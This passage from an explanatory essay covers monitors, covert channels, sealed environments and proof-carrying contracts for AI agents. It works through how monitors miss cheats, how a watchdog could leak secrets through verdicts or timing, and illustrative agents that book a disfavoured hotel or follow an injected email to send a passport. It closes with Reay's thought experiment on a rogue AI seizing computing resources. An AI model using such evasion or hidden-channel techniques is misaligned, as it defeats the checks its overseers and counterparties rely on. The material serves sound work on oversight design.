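| Provide the service within 60 steps of payment | Yes | A halted agent takes no more steps |
| Let nothing about a secret affect the messages | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different |

This kind of monitor can't enforce the 60-second rule, even though the rule is a safety property. It can enforce the 60-step rule by halting the agent, but the customer may then get nothing. Schneider also describes a monitor that prevents a seller from doing anything except serving the customer once the customer has paid, though the seller can still stop altogether. In the swap, a monitor could likewise prevent an agent from selling the promised sensors to somebody else, but couldn't make it ship them.

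A monitor can record a missed deadline. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes monitors for rules that require one event to follow another within a fixed time. When a monitor detects a breach, it enters a "violated" state that it can never leave, so a late response doesn't erase the breach. A contract could then take the agent's deposit.

More powerful monitors can do more than halt the agent. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes some that suppress individual actions and others that insert actions on the agent's behalf. A monitor that can issue the shipping order itself can enforce a promise to ship, as long as the goods are in the warehouse. But Paul would have to give the monitor control of his goods, the kind of power that made it a threat.

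The same work gives two standards for judging such monitors. A monitor is sound if an agent under its control never violates the rule, and transparent if it leaves valid behaviour unchanged. A monitor that blocks every action is sound for any safety property, but it is useless because it blocks valid actions too.

Both standards require that the monitor see every relevant step and that the agent be unable to alter the monitor. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that the rule against sending holds only if the people who wrote it have identified them all.

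### How much a monitor has to remember

Some safety properties require a monitor whose memory grows without limit. Schneider's example is a rule that a number must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. He expected a modest, fixed amount of memory to be enough for the rules people want in practice.

The amount of memory a monitor needs depends on how many different histories it has to tell apart. The rule against sending after reading needs one bit. A rule that an agent may ship at most 100 sensors needs a count from 0 to 100, which fits in seven bits.

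Suppose an agent must never ship the same order twice, and there are a million possible order numbers. The monitor has to record which numbers the agent has already used, so it needs a million bits, one for each number. With fewer bits, at least two different sets of used numbers would leave its memory in the same state. The monitor would treat a number that is in only one of those sets the same way in both cases, so it would either allow a repeated order or block a new one.

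The firms can avoid this by requiring agents to use order numbers from lowest to highest. The monitor then has to store only the last number, which takes 20 bits. An agent can't go back to a number it skipped, but this is a small inconvenience.

A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, but that is enough to store an agent's source code if the code is short. Twenty bits can't store even one line, so a small memory also limits how much information a monitor can keep from each inspection.

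### When the monitor makes mistakes

As with sampled proofs, a larger deposit can deter cheating even when the monitor misses some of it, but a monitor may also accuse honest agents. Suppose each agent in the swap pays a deposit *t* that it forfeits whenever the watchdog reports it for cheating. Neither agent receives a forfeited deposit, so neither gains from a false report. The watchdog reports a cheating agent with probability *d* and an honest agent with probability *f*.

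If its counterpart ships, an agent expects 3 − *ft* from shipping and 5 − *dt* from keeping its goods. Shipping is at least as good when

(*d* − *f*)*t* ≥ 2.

If the counterpart keeps its goods, (*d* − *f*)*t* only has to reach 1, so a deposit that meets the first condition is enough in both cases. With *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, the deposit must be at least about 4.4, and an honest agent loses about 0.22 per swap to false alarms.

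| Detection rate *d* | False-alarm rate *f* | Smallest deposit | Honest agent's average loss | Average payoff when both ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.35 | 0.12 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.44 | 0.22 | 2.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the agents lose at least as much to false alarms as they gain by cooperating, since each would get 1 without a deal. The smallest deposit is 2/(*d* − *f*), so an honest agent loses 2*f*/(*d* − *f*) on average. This is less than the 2 gained by cooperating only if *f* is below half of *d*, so a watchdog that raises false alarms more often than that is not worth having, whatever the size of the deposit.

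Two monitors can help if their errors are independent. Suppose each has a detection rate *d* of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.05, and an agent forfeits its deposit only if both report it. Together they have a detection rate of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 0.0025. The required deposit rises to 8.1, but the honest agent's loss falls to 0.02. If one report is enough, the required deposit falls to 3.1 and the loss rises to 0.30. Two copies of the same monitor would make the same mistakes, so the second would add nothing.

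The detection rate also depends on how hard the cheat tries. Paul can test dishonest programs against a private copy of the watchdog, as he could with any public checker, until one passes. A watchdog that catches half of all cheats in a trial may catch almost none that have prepared like this. To make preparation harder, Peter and Paul could agree on a long list of checks and have the watchdog select some at random after both have committed to their programs.

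### The confinement problem

Paul's worry is that the watchdog might pass his secrets to Peter. Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer can use another person's program without letting it leak the customer's data to that person. If the program does its job badly, the customer can see the errors and use them as evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

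Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

| Channel | Lampson's example | The same leak from a watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The program writes the data to a file that its owner can read later | The watchdog copies Paul's code to a place where Peter can read it |
| Legitimate output | The program encodes the data in the bill | The watchdog chooses its verdicts so that they spell out Paul's lowest price |
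| Covert channel, which nobody intended for communication | The program varies how heavily it uses the machine, and another program measures the slowdown | The watchdog delays each verdict by a meaningful number of seconds |

His remedy starts with a program that keeps no memory from one use to the next. Any program it calls must be trustworthy or confined too. The customer must also determine everything that passes through the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published rates. For covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down or create pointless disk activity to hide the real pattern.

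In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting how much information the channels can carry.

If Peter and Paul pay a fixed amount for the watchdog's resources in advance, and it publishes only at a set time, neither the bill nor the delay depends on what it found. But Lampson's rule against keeping memory from one inspection to the next conflicts with any task that requires the watchdog to keep a count. A seven-bit counter lets it carry over at most seven bits.

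### Counting the bits

The number of possible sequences of verdicts limits how much they can reveal, because a choice among *n* messages carries at most log₂ *n* bits. If the watchdog publishes one of three verdicts on Paul each day ("law-abiding", "warning" or "not enough resources"), each carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Over 30 days there are 3³⁰ possible sequences, about 206 trillion, so the verdicts reveal at most about 47.5 bits in total.

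Whether that is acceptable depends on the secret. If Paul's lowest price is a whole number from 0 to 100, a malicious watchdog could reveal it in five verdicts, which have 243 possible sequences. A 256-bit private key would take 162 verdicts, or a little over five months, and the weights of a large model would take millions of years.

An honest watchdog reveals far less. If it reports Paul as law-abiding 98% of the time and gives each of the other verdicts 1% of the time, 30 independent verdicts carry about 4.8 bits on average. But even an honest watchdog can be used to spy on Paul if Peter chooses what it looks for. Peter could add the pattern "lowest price below 50" on Monday and, depending on the answer, "below 25" or "below 75" on Tuesday. Seven such questions are enough to find the price. Paul should therefore insist on approving the list of patterns and keeping it unchanged for the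 whole period.

The limit of 47.5 bits covers only the content of the verdicts. If the watchdog can choose in which second of a given minute to publish, its timing can carry another 5.9 bits a day, or 177 bits over the 30 days, almost four times as much as the verdicts. Publishing at exactly noon each day removes this hidden channel.

### Computing an answer without a monitor

Peter and Paul can answer some questions without a third party that sees their secrets. In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result from their private inputs, and each learns only the result and whatever it implies. In Andrew Yao's classic example from 1982, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth.

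A common method for two parties is the garbled circuit. Suppose two firms want to know whether both are willing to trade, but neither wants to reveal its interest to a firm that isn't interested. Each has a private bit, 1 for willing and 0 for unwilling, and the result should be 1 only if both bits are 1. They could proceed as follows:

1. The first firm creates two random keys for each input and two for the result. One key of each pair stands for 0 and the other for 1.
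2. It writes down the four possible combinations of inputs. For each, it encrypts the correct result key with the two matching input keys, so that only somebody with both can decrypt it. It shuffles the four encrypted entries and sends them to the second firm.
3. It also sends the key for its own bit. The key looks random, so the second firm can't tell which bit it stands for.
4. The second firm gets the key for its own bit by oblivious transfer, a procedure that lets it receive one of two keys without seeing the other and without revealing which one it chose.
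5. The second firm can now decrypt exactly one entry, which gives it one result key. The first firm reveals which result key means 0 and which means 1, and the second firm announces the result.

If the second firm is unwilling, the result is 0 whatever the first firm's bit is, so the second firm learns nothing about that bit. Larger calculations combine many such steps, with the result keys of one step serving as input keys for the next. Two firms could use this method to find out whether the buyer's highest price is above the seller's lowest without revealing either price.

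The method protects the inputs but doesn't check that they are true. If the firms use it to inspect each other's programs, the second firm can enter FairBot but run DefectBot, so they still need attestation. This basic version also assumes that both firms follow the procedure. The first firm could falsify the result by encrypting the wrong entries, and preventing this takes additional work.

The other obstacle is computing time, which grows with the size of the calculation. This is no problem when comparing two prices, but a language model performs billions of operations for every token. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 100-token reply takes more than eight hours.

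### A sealed model as go-between

Many questions between agents are also too vague to turn into a circuit. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the parties give their secrets to a language model in a sealed environment. They first agree on the model, its prompt, and which inputs and outputs are allowed. The model keeps nothing after answering. Several research groups could submit descriptions of their current projects and receive only a single yes or no on whether any of them are competing.

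The proposal could also improve on the watchdog's list of patterns, because a language model can recognise a forbidden instruction in unfamiliar wording. If part of an agent's program is secret, a public model could inspect it inside the sealed environment and report whether it violates the counterpart's conditions. However, Shumailov and colleagues point out that attackers can also practise offline against an open model.

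They acknowledge that these guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because they depend on the model's competence and the environment around it. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, it approved only 14% of the correct ones, and 17% of those it approved were wrong. Current models are much stronger, but the parties would still have to measure the error rates on their own task before setting a deposit. The model succeeded more often at writing a correct program to do the check, which suggests using it to write the monitor rather than to be the monitor.

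*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a sealed environment to an old problem in economics. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without. The inventor keeps it secret and gets 40, while the investor gets nothing.

In this scheme, each side sends an AI agent into a TEE, the sealed hardware used for attestation. The inventor's agent reveals everything to the investor's agent, and the two bargain. If they agree, the TEE releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the whole conversation. With equal bargaining power, the two sides split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. The investor can also cap its agent's budget to limit any overpayment.

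Because attackers can break TEEs, Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the encrypted secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. They apply a deterrence calculation like the watchdog's, with a probability *p* of detecting a breach and a penalty *C*. But their formula is inconsistent about the chance of catching the group, since the first half uses *p*ᵏ, the chance of detecting every breach, and the second uses 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance of detecting at least one. With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the first implies that a secret worth up to 0.43*C* is safe, and the second up to 21*C*. The second makes more sense if one detected breach exposes the whole group, but it also requires the chances of detection to be independent.

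Duddu and He built a working system of this general kind on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, and tested it with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sealing the model in a TEE did not stop it from repeating secrets in its answers, and 49% to 100% of the answers to queries designed to extract secrets revealed some. The researchers then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model that checks every answer and has it rewritten if necessary, which reduced the rate to between 0% and 4%. The system also generates the same number of tokens for every answer, so that its timing doesn't reveal the answer's length.

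The protection made the system slower. One model took 1.9 seconds to answer a question about a document, the check took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting, when needed, took 29.4 seconds. The true leakage rates may also be slightly higher than the low rates reported. The researchers used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers for paraphrased secrets and to judge afterwards whether any had leaked, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the checker. A simple search for exact copies of the secrets doesn't have this weakness, and it gave similar results.

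If each answer independently has a 4% chance of leaking private information, the chance of at least one leak in 30 answers is 71%. A monitor limited to three possible verdicts can reveal at most about 47.5 bits in 30 answers, even if its designer is malicious, as long as information leaks only through the verdicts. Free text has no comparably small limit, so agents that need only a yes or no should not let the monitor write anything longer.

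Agents also have to trust the sealed environment enough to use it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention. A judge model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

| What the model learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
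| It is in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than when they had only the unsupported claim. After a passed attestation, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less, with GPT-4o's disclosure falling by 71%. On average, the unsupported claim made a much bigger difference than the proof. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, language models that could negotiate in such an environment formed fewer and weaker alliances than those that couldn't.

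The experiment didn't use a TEE, and the attestation was only a line of text, so the models that distrusted it were right. A model can't tell from its prompt whether an attestation is genuine. Its principal could instead keep the secret out of the prompt and have an ordinary program check the attestation's signature, measurement and nonce, then give the model the secret only if all three are correct.

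## Contracts that require a proof before each action

A program can withhold a secret until an attestation passes, so it doesn't have to trust the language model requesting the secret. The same arrangement can cover everything an agent does. An ordinary program holds the money, documents and passwords, and carries out an action only when the agent supplies a proof that the action complies with the contract. This kind of contract is supposed to make breaches impossible instead of using fines and deposits to make them unprofitable.

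### From programs to actions

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's rule. George Necula introduced it in 1997 so that people could safely run programs from suppliers they don't trust. The early rules were modest, such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating one kind of data as another.

The scheme is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Suppose a supplier claims that 1,022,117 is not a prime number. A recipient who tried dividing it by each prime in turn would not find a divisor until the 169th. If the supplier points out that 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,022,117, the recipient can check the claim with one multiplication. The recipient also doesn't need to know who found the proof or why, because a proof that passes the check is valid even if the supplier is dishonest.

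*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extended the idea from programs to physical actions. Under a "provable contract", secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification before a device takes it, much as a smart contract checks the conditions for a payment. A DNA synthesiser would need a proof of safety before making a molecule, and a drone would need one before taking off. Meta-contracts would restrict what other contracts may contain and how people can change them. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to find proofs too complex for people to discover. The program that checks the proofs could still be small, and one checker for the Metamath proof language has only 300 lines of Python.

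They also expected that the programs on such hardware would generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. This would exclude most current agents. But Tegmark and Omohundro also mention the possibility of requiring an AI that nobody understands to prove that each action it recommends is safe. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026), Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi work out such a system, called PC2.

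### The travel contract and the Airlock

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent. The contract has these terms:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 EUR, including fees.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
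- The agency earns 300 EUR, separate from the travel budget, once it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 EUR back.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties choose an "expert" to decide. In this case, the expert is a particular language model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The contract treats its recorded answer as true.

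The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed environment that holds the passport and the 300 EUR. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to run one of the contract's tools. Both parties use attestation to check the Airlock's software before they sign. The physical attacks on TEEs described earlier suggest that neither the family nor the agency should host the Airlock, although Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that anyone may.

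The formal contract has five main parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the tools would report about the matters that the contract covers | Money committed, ratings, bookings, recipients of the passport, visa status and time |
| Constraint, C | A condition that the state must satisfy at every instant while the contract runs | The limits on spending, ratings and disclosure |
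| View | The part of the state that the agent can see | Everything except the passport's contents |
| Tools | Actions that the agent may request, each with a model of its possible effects | Rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport, collect the payment |
| Control step | Actions that only the Airlock can take | Start the contract, wait, or end it with a refund |

### What the agent has to prove

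Each action goes through the following steps:

1. The Airlock publishes the current view.
2. The agent chooses a tool and an input, such as a hotel and a price, and submits them with a proof.
3. The Airlock writes out the statement that the proof has to establish.
4. A checker goes through the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock runs the tool and records the result. Otherwise it does nothing and tells the agent why, and the agent can try again.

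If the agent wrote the statement in step 3, it could redefine the notation to make the statement trivially true and then prove it. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case where AI agents did this to a system that accepted Lean proofs.

The statement is called the obligation. Let *v* be the view, *i* the input, and D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) the tool's model, which is true if a call that begins in state *s* could pass through state *s*′ at any point. The obligation is that, for every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*) true,

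- D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) is true for at least one state *s*′, and
- C(*s*′) is true for every such *s*′.

A state is active when the contract is running. The agent has to consider every compliant state that it can't rule out from what it sees, and every effect that the model allows.

Suppose the agent has committed 1,800 EUR and wants to book a room for 260 EUR in a hotel with a rating of 8. The total stays at 1,800 EUR if the booking fails and rises to 2,060 EUR if it succeeds. The higher total violates the limit, so the obligation is false and a sound checker won't accept any proof of it. The agent could still book a room for 200 EUR. It can't argue that the hotel will probably charge less than 260 EUR, because each booking counts toward the budget at its maximum cost.

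Hidden information makes the requirement stricter. If the view showed only that the total was between 1,700 and 1,800 EUR, the agent would need a proof that holds for every amount in that range. It couldn't book the 260 EUR room even if the true total was 1,700 EUR.

A tool's model can leave out situations in which nobody should use the tool. The model allows no states in those situations, so the claim that every allowed state complies would be trivially true. Requiring the model to allow at least one state prevents an agent from using the tool on the strength of that claim. The payment tool's model, for example, covers only states in which the goal holds, so the agent can collect the 300 EUR only by proving that it has booked the trip and obtained the visa. The family cannot veto a payment that the agent has proved is due.

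*Proof-Carrying Contracts* illustrates the system with an agent that keeps trying to break the terms. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating. It asks the expert, which gives the hotel a 5, and gets the same recorded answer when it asks again. Later, it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a fraudulent address, and tries to follow them. The agent has no valid proof for either action, so the Airlock blocks both without having to recognise the commission or the fraud.

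Many other safeguards use a fixed rule to decide which actions to allow. For example, a limit of 600 EUR per night would keep a three-night stay within the budget. But it would also reject a plan with one night at 900 EUR and two at 500 EUR, even though the total of 1,900 EUR is within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that, given the same view and tool models, no safe rule can allow an action whose obligation is false. PC2 can therefore allow everything that a safe rule allows, as long as the agent finds the proofs.

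### Changes while the agent looks for a proof

The state may change while the agent searches for a proof and the checker examines it. During this time, the Airlock keeps running control steps, in which it waits for a set period, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Each request specifies the view it relies on and an allowance *n*, and the proof must cover every active state reachable in up to *n* control steps. The request expires if more than *n* steps pass or the agent runs another tool in the meantime.

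A delay doesn't affect the budget in the travel contract, because only the agent's own bookings change the total. It matters more in another of the paper's examples, in which an agent rents computers and the bill keeps rising. Suppose the budget is 100 EUR, the bill so far is 70 EUR, the current jobs cost up to 2 EUR a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. The contract must keep enough money in reserve to stop the jobs, so its constraint is

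bill + 5 × cost per minute ≤ 100.

The left side is currently 80. The agent wants to add jobs that would raise the cost to 4 EUR a minute. If the jobs start instantly, the bill must be no more than 80 EUR when they start. Each control step waits one minute and adds at most 2 EUR to the bill, so the agent can prove its request for an allowance of up to five steps. It can't prove it for six, because the bill could then reach 82 EUR, which would make the left side 102.

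The reserve also protects the budget when the agent waits. Before each wait, the control step checks that enough money would remain afterwards to stop the jobs. If not, it stops them immediately.

### The commitment and completion theorems

The commitment theorem guarantees that the state satisfies C at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction, like the argument about versions of an agent. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C. After that, every action it takes is either a control step proved safe beforehand or a tool call with a valid proof. Each action keeps C true throughout, so the next one also starts in a state that satisfies C.

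The completion theorem concerns how the contract ends. A contract in the paper's standard form ends in at most one of three ways:

- **Void.** The conditions for starting did not hold, and the agent never made a call.
- **Settled.** The Airlock ran the agreed payment procedure from a state in which the goal held.
- **Terminated.** The Airlock found a reason to end the contract, such as a deadline, and ran the agreed procedure, such as a refund.

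Settlement or termination begins by the deadline, if there is one. Neither theorem guarantees that anybody books the trip. Like Schneider's monitors, the Airlock can stop an agent from acting but can't make it act, and it can't guarantee that a bank completes a transfer.

These results depend on the following assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail in the travel contract |
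|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Each model includes every state that running its tool can lead to | After a timeout, the booking tool tries again and records two rooms |
| Safe control | The Airlock starts in a compliant state, and its own steps preserve compliance | A control step waits past the deadline |
| Faithful execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call that it checked | Somebody changes the price after the check |
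| Fidelity | The recorded state remains a true description of the world | The payment company charges a fee that the record leaves out |
| Adequacy | If the record is true and satisfies C, the world is safe, and a recorded goal is a real one | The family wants to limit the cost of the whole trip, but C counts only hotels |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent already has its own copy of the passport |

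The first four are enough for claims about the recorded state. To conclude that the family's money is really safe, we also need fidelity and adequacy. With isolation, the result holds for every possible agent, because nobody has to predict what a particular agent might do outside the Airlock. Isolation doesn't automatically keep secrets from the company that runs the agent's language model, which can read any observations the agent sends it even though no tool disclosed anything.

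The parties can rely less on any one checker by requiring several to accept the same proof. A false proof then passes only if every checker makes a mistake.

Ciliberto and colleagues provide definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean 4. The paper doesn't list which of its theorems these proofs cover, and refers readers to the code repository instead. Lean proofs also can't show that a payment company respects its limits.

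The paper reports no measurements of practical use, and its session with the misbehaving agent is only an illustration. It recommends that a future evaluation measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time, how much useful work they complete, and what resources that work takes. The evaluation should also count refused calls, since an Airlock that refused every call would have a perfect safety record.

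### Clauses that no program can decide

A clause can be precise even if no program can always decide whether it holds. A client might, for example, let an agent install a program on a server only if the program eventually stops. Turing proved that no checker can tell for every program whether it will stop.

The Airlock only has to check a proof that the agent supplies. For example, if the agent wants to install a program that counts down from 100 and stops at zero, it can prove that the counter falls at every step and therefore reaches zero. The checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones, and it always finishes because the proof has a finite number of lines. If the agent can't find a proof that a program stops, the Airlock won't install that program, even if it would have stopped. This limits what the agent can do, but it ensures that nobody breaks the contract.

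Ciliberto and colleagues proved that if a contract's obligations are undecidable, any safe rule that a program can always evaluate must reject some actions whose obligations are true. PC2 can allow one of these actions, but only if the agent finds a proof before its request expires. The Airlock's own tests for when to wait, correct a problem or end the contract must still be decidable, because no agent supplies proofs for them.

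### What other agent contracts guarantee

Other researchers have proposed contracts that require less of the agent. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes an agent that tests a client's website for security weaknesses. The contract limits the agent to two kinds of read requests, at most 10,000 in total, to addresses under example.com. The agent may report its findings only to the operator's dashboard.

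A monitor checks five conditions before each action. The target must be in scope, the contract must allow this type of action, no clause may forbid it, the budget must cover it, and any declared disclosure must go to an authorised recipient. In one example, a website redirects the agent to another domain, and a page contains hidden instructions to send the agent's findings to an attacker. The monitor blocks both resulting requests, whatever the agent's reasons for making them.

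David and colleagues proved that every sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies the contract, even if the agent is malicious, and they checked the core theorems in Lean. The proof assumes that the monitor sees a correct description of every relevant action before it happens. This can be difficult in practice, because encryption may hide the kind of request an agent is sending from a monitor deep in the operating system. The guarantee doesn't cover the contents of permitted messages, so an agent could hide a secret in one. It also doesn't cover the consequences of permitted actions, so an agent keeps the contract even if its permitted request crashes the client's website.

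*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) focuses on limiting resources. It describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification, unnoticed, for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contract specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource budgets, time limit, success criteria and conditions for stopping. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it gives out must total no more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens, for example, can't give 60,000 to each of two helpers.

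In Ye and Tan's experiments, these contracts reduced token use by 90% in tasks with repeated rounds of work, and delegated budgets never exceeded the original one. However, the system may not know how many tokens a call used until it finishes. If an agent has used 95,000 of its 100,000 tokens and the next call takes 10,000, the contract ends 5,000 tokens over budget. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* notes that Ye and Tan distinguish between preventing further calls and preventing an overrun within a single call.

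Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) treats compliance, drift and recovery as matters of probability. This may suit agents whose behaviour nobody can fully specify, but it gives a weaker guarantee than requiring a proof before each action, because even small chances of a violation add up over many actions.

| Framework | What it guarantees under its assumptions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
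| *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | The constraint holds at every instant, including during a call | Whether agents can find the proofs they need |
| David and colleagues | Every action that passes the monitor complies | The contents of allowed messages and the consequences of allowed actions |
| Ye and Tan | Delegated budgets fit within the original one, and the agent stops once it reaches a limit | An overrun within a single call |
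| Bhardwaj | Probabilistic results about compliance, drift and recovery | Whether any particular action complies |

A framework's name can imply a stronger guarantee than the framework gives. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), for example, uses "proof" to mean structured evidence such as approval receipts. This evidence can help people hold an agent to account, but it doesn't mathematically establish that an action is safe.

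### Proofs about models and the physical world

Formal proofs apply to models, and no proof can show that a model matches the physical world. Brian Cantwell Smith made this point about computer systems in 1985, and Ciliberto and colleagues accept it. They also cite research that found failures in the specifications of formally verified systems and in the connections between those systems and unverified components.

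The objection is most serious for Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that secure hardware could make it "provably physically impossible" to violate a contract. A proof can show that a chip's design never runs unapproved code, but it assumes that the physical chip matches the design and that an attacker can't interfere with it in ways the proof's model leaves out. TEE.fail was an attack of this kind. Proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only harmless molecules would be harder still, because the proof would need a model of human biology. If that model were wrong, a valid proof could approve a dangerous molecule.

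Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely. They suggest that people write the specifications with help from AI, starting with requirements that are easier to formalise, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This makes the task more manageable but doesn't remove the objection, because an intruder who steals valid credentials can get in without violating that requirement.

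PC2 needs a model only of the quantities that a contract mentions, and it makes the remaining assumptions explicit. In the case of payments, three conditions connect the record to the money:

1. The Airlock records the maximum amount of each payment before it sends the instruction.
2. Only the Airlock has the credentials to send instructions from the account.
3. The payment company never charges more than the maximum in the instruction.

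The actual charges are therefore no more than the recorded total, which is at most 2,000 EUR. The order in condition 1 matters because if the Airlock recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, an agent with 1,800 EUR committed could book two rooms at 200 EUR each before the first receipt, for a total of 2,200 EUR. Recording the maximum beforehand also covers charges that arrive after the contract closes.

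The makers of the Airlock can verify much of the first two conditions, but the third is a company's promise. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends that the parties record how they handle each assumption. They might prove it, name a party that takes responsibility for it, run tests to reduce the risk, or accept the risk. They could also use deposits or insurance to compensate for failures. Developers can package the payment tools with their models and proofs for reuse in other contracts, as long as the other tools in those contracts don't cause changes that the payment model leaves out.

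This is a reasonable answer for payments, because payment companies can already enforce spending limits and people can test whether they do. It helps much less with the DNA synthesiser, because recording that nobody fully understands the biology doesn't make the molecule safer.

Even a faithful record won't help if the contract specifies the wrong thing. The travel contract's goal formula requires a room for each of the three nights but doesn't require the rooms to be in the same city. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets its 300 EUR back but may still owe up to 2,000 EUR for hotels. The expert is another weak point, since a hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model.

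Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI "formalizers" to narrow this specification gap, but leave developing and testing the idea to future work. A formalizer would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that the contract allows but nobody wants, such as a flight and a hotel booked for different dates. The parties would then correct the clauses before signing.

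### Agreements that harm outsiders

A contract can also do what its parties want and harm somebody else. Two sellers' agents could use a fine to deter each other from cutting prices, as described earlier, but a seller with a large enough order to win might cut its price anyway and pay the fine. If both agents run in Airlocks with the clause "never sell below 100 EUR", neither can go below that price. Secret price cuts often undermine such agreements, so making them impossible could keep prices high for longer.

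Threats could also become more credible, as they do when an agent publishes its program. For example, an extortionist could place a stolen file in an Airlock whose termination procedure publishes the file if no payment arrives by Friday. The target could not hope for the extortionist to back down.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that credible commitments can also support threats and harmful coordination. They suggest that some contracts could require extra approval or disclosure, and that Airlocks could limit which tools and resources are available. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts could build such restrictions into the system, for example by requiring every contract to comply with local law.

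But many harmful agreements would be hard for a machine to recognise. A shop owner might use the clause "never sell below 100 EUR" to stop their agent from giving away stock, while two rivals might use it to fix prices. To distinguish the two cases, the checker would need to know about the rivals' other contracts and communications, which they have good reason to hide. Whoever wrote the meta-contracts would also have power over everyone else's agreements.

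If anyone can host an Airlock, two companies could easily avoid one host's restrictions by finding another host or running the open software themselves. Effective restrictions would therefore have to apply to the services that the contracts rely on, such as payment companies, or to the principals under ordinary law.

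## A proposed society of AIs that monitor one another

Payment companies and courts can restrain agents only while the agents can't overpower or outwit them. In a 2018 series of eight LessWrong essays, Douglas Reay asked how AIs could hold one another to an agreement if they could rewrite their own code and become far more capable than people. His design combines several tools described so far, including limited monitors, signed hashes, version histories and penalties. It is a thought experiment, with no proofs or working program.

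Under the agreement, no AI may improve itself faster than a set pace. Reay calls the AIs that keep the agreement the posse, and an AI that breaks it a rogue. The posse responds to a rogue by taking away its computers, changing its code, or threatening to do so until it gives in.

### When breaking the agreement pays

*Defect or Cooperate*, the third essay, describes a hypothetical group of ten equally strong AIs that each control a tenth of the available computing resources. One of them is Clippy, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If Clippy tries to seize everything, it either succeeds or ends up with nothing. If it cooperates, it keeps its tenth unless another AI seizes everything.

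Let *w* be the probability that the posse defeats a rogue. If all the resources together are worth 1, Reay's figures make an attempted seizure worth 1 − *w* and cooperation worth *w*/10:

| Chance that the posse wins | Value of cooperating | Value of attempting a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The two values are equal when *w* is 10/11, or about 91%. With *n* equal AIs, the threshold is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a society of 20 needs a posse that wins more than 95% of the time. Reay points out that AIs with overlapping goals would gain more from cooperation than their own share. If cooperating gave Clippy half of what it could achieve by owning everything, the posse would need to win only two times in three.

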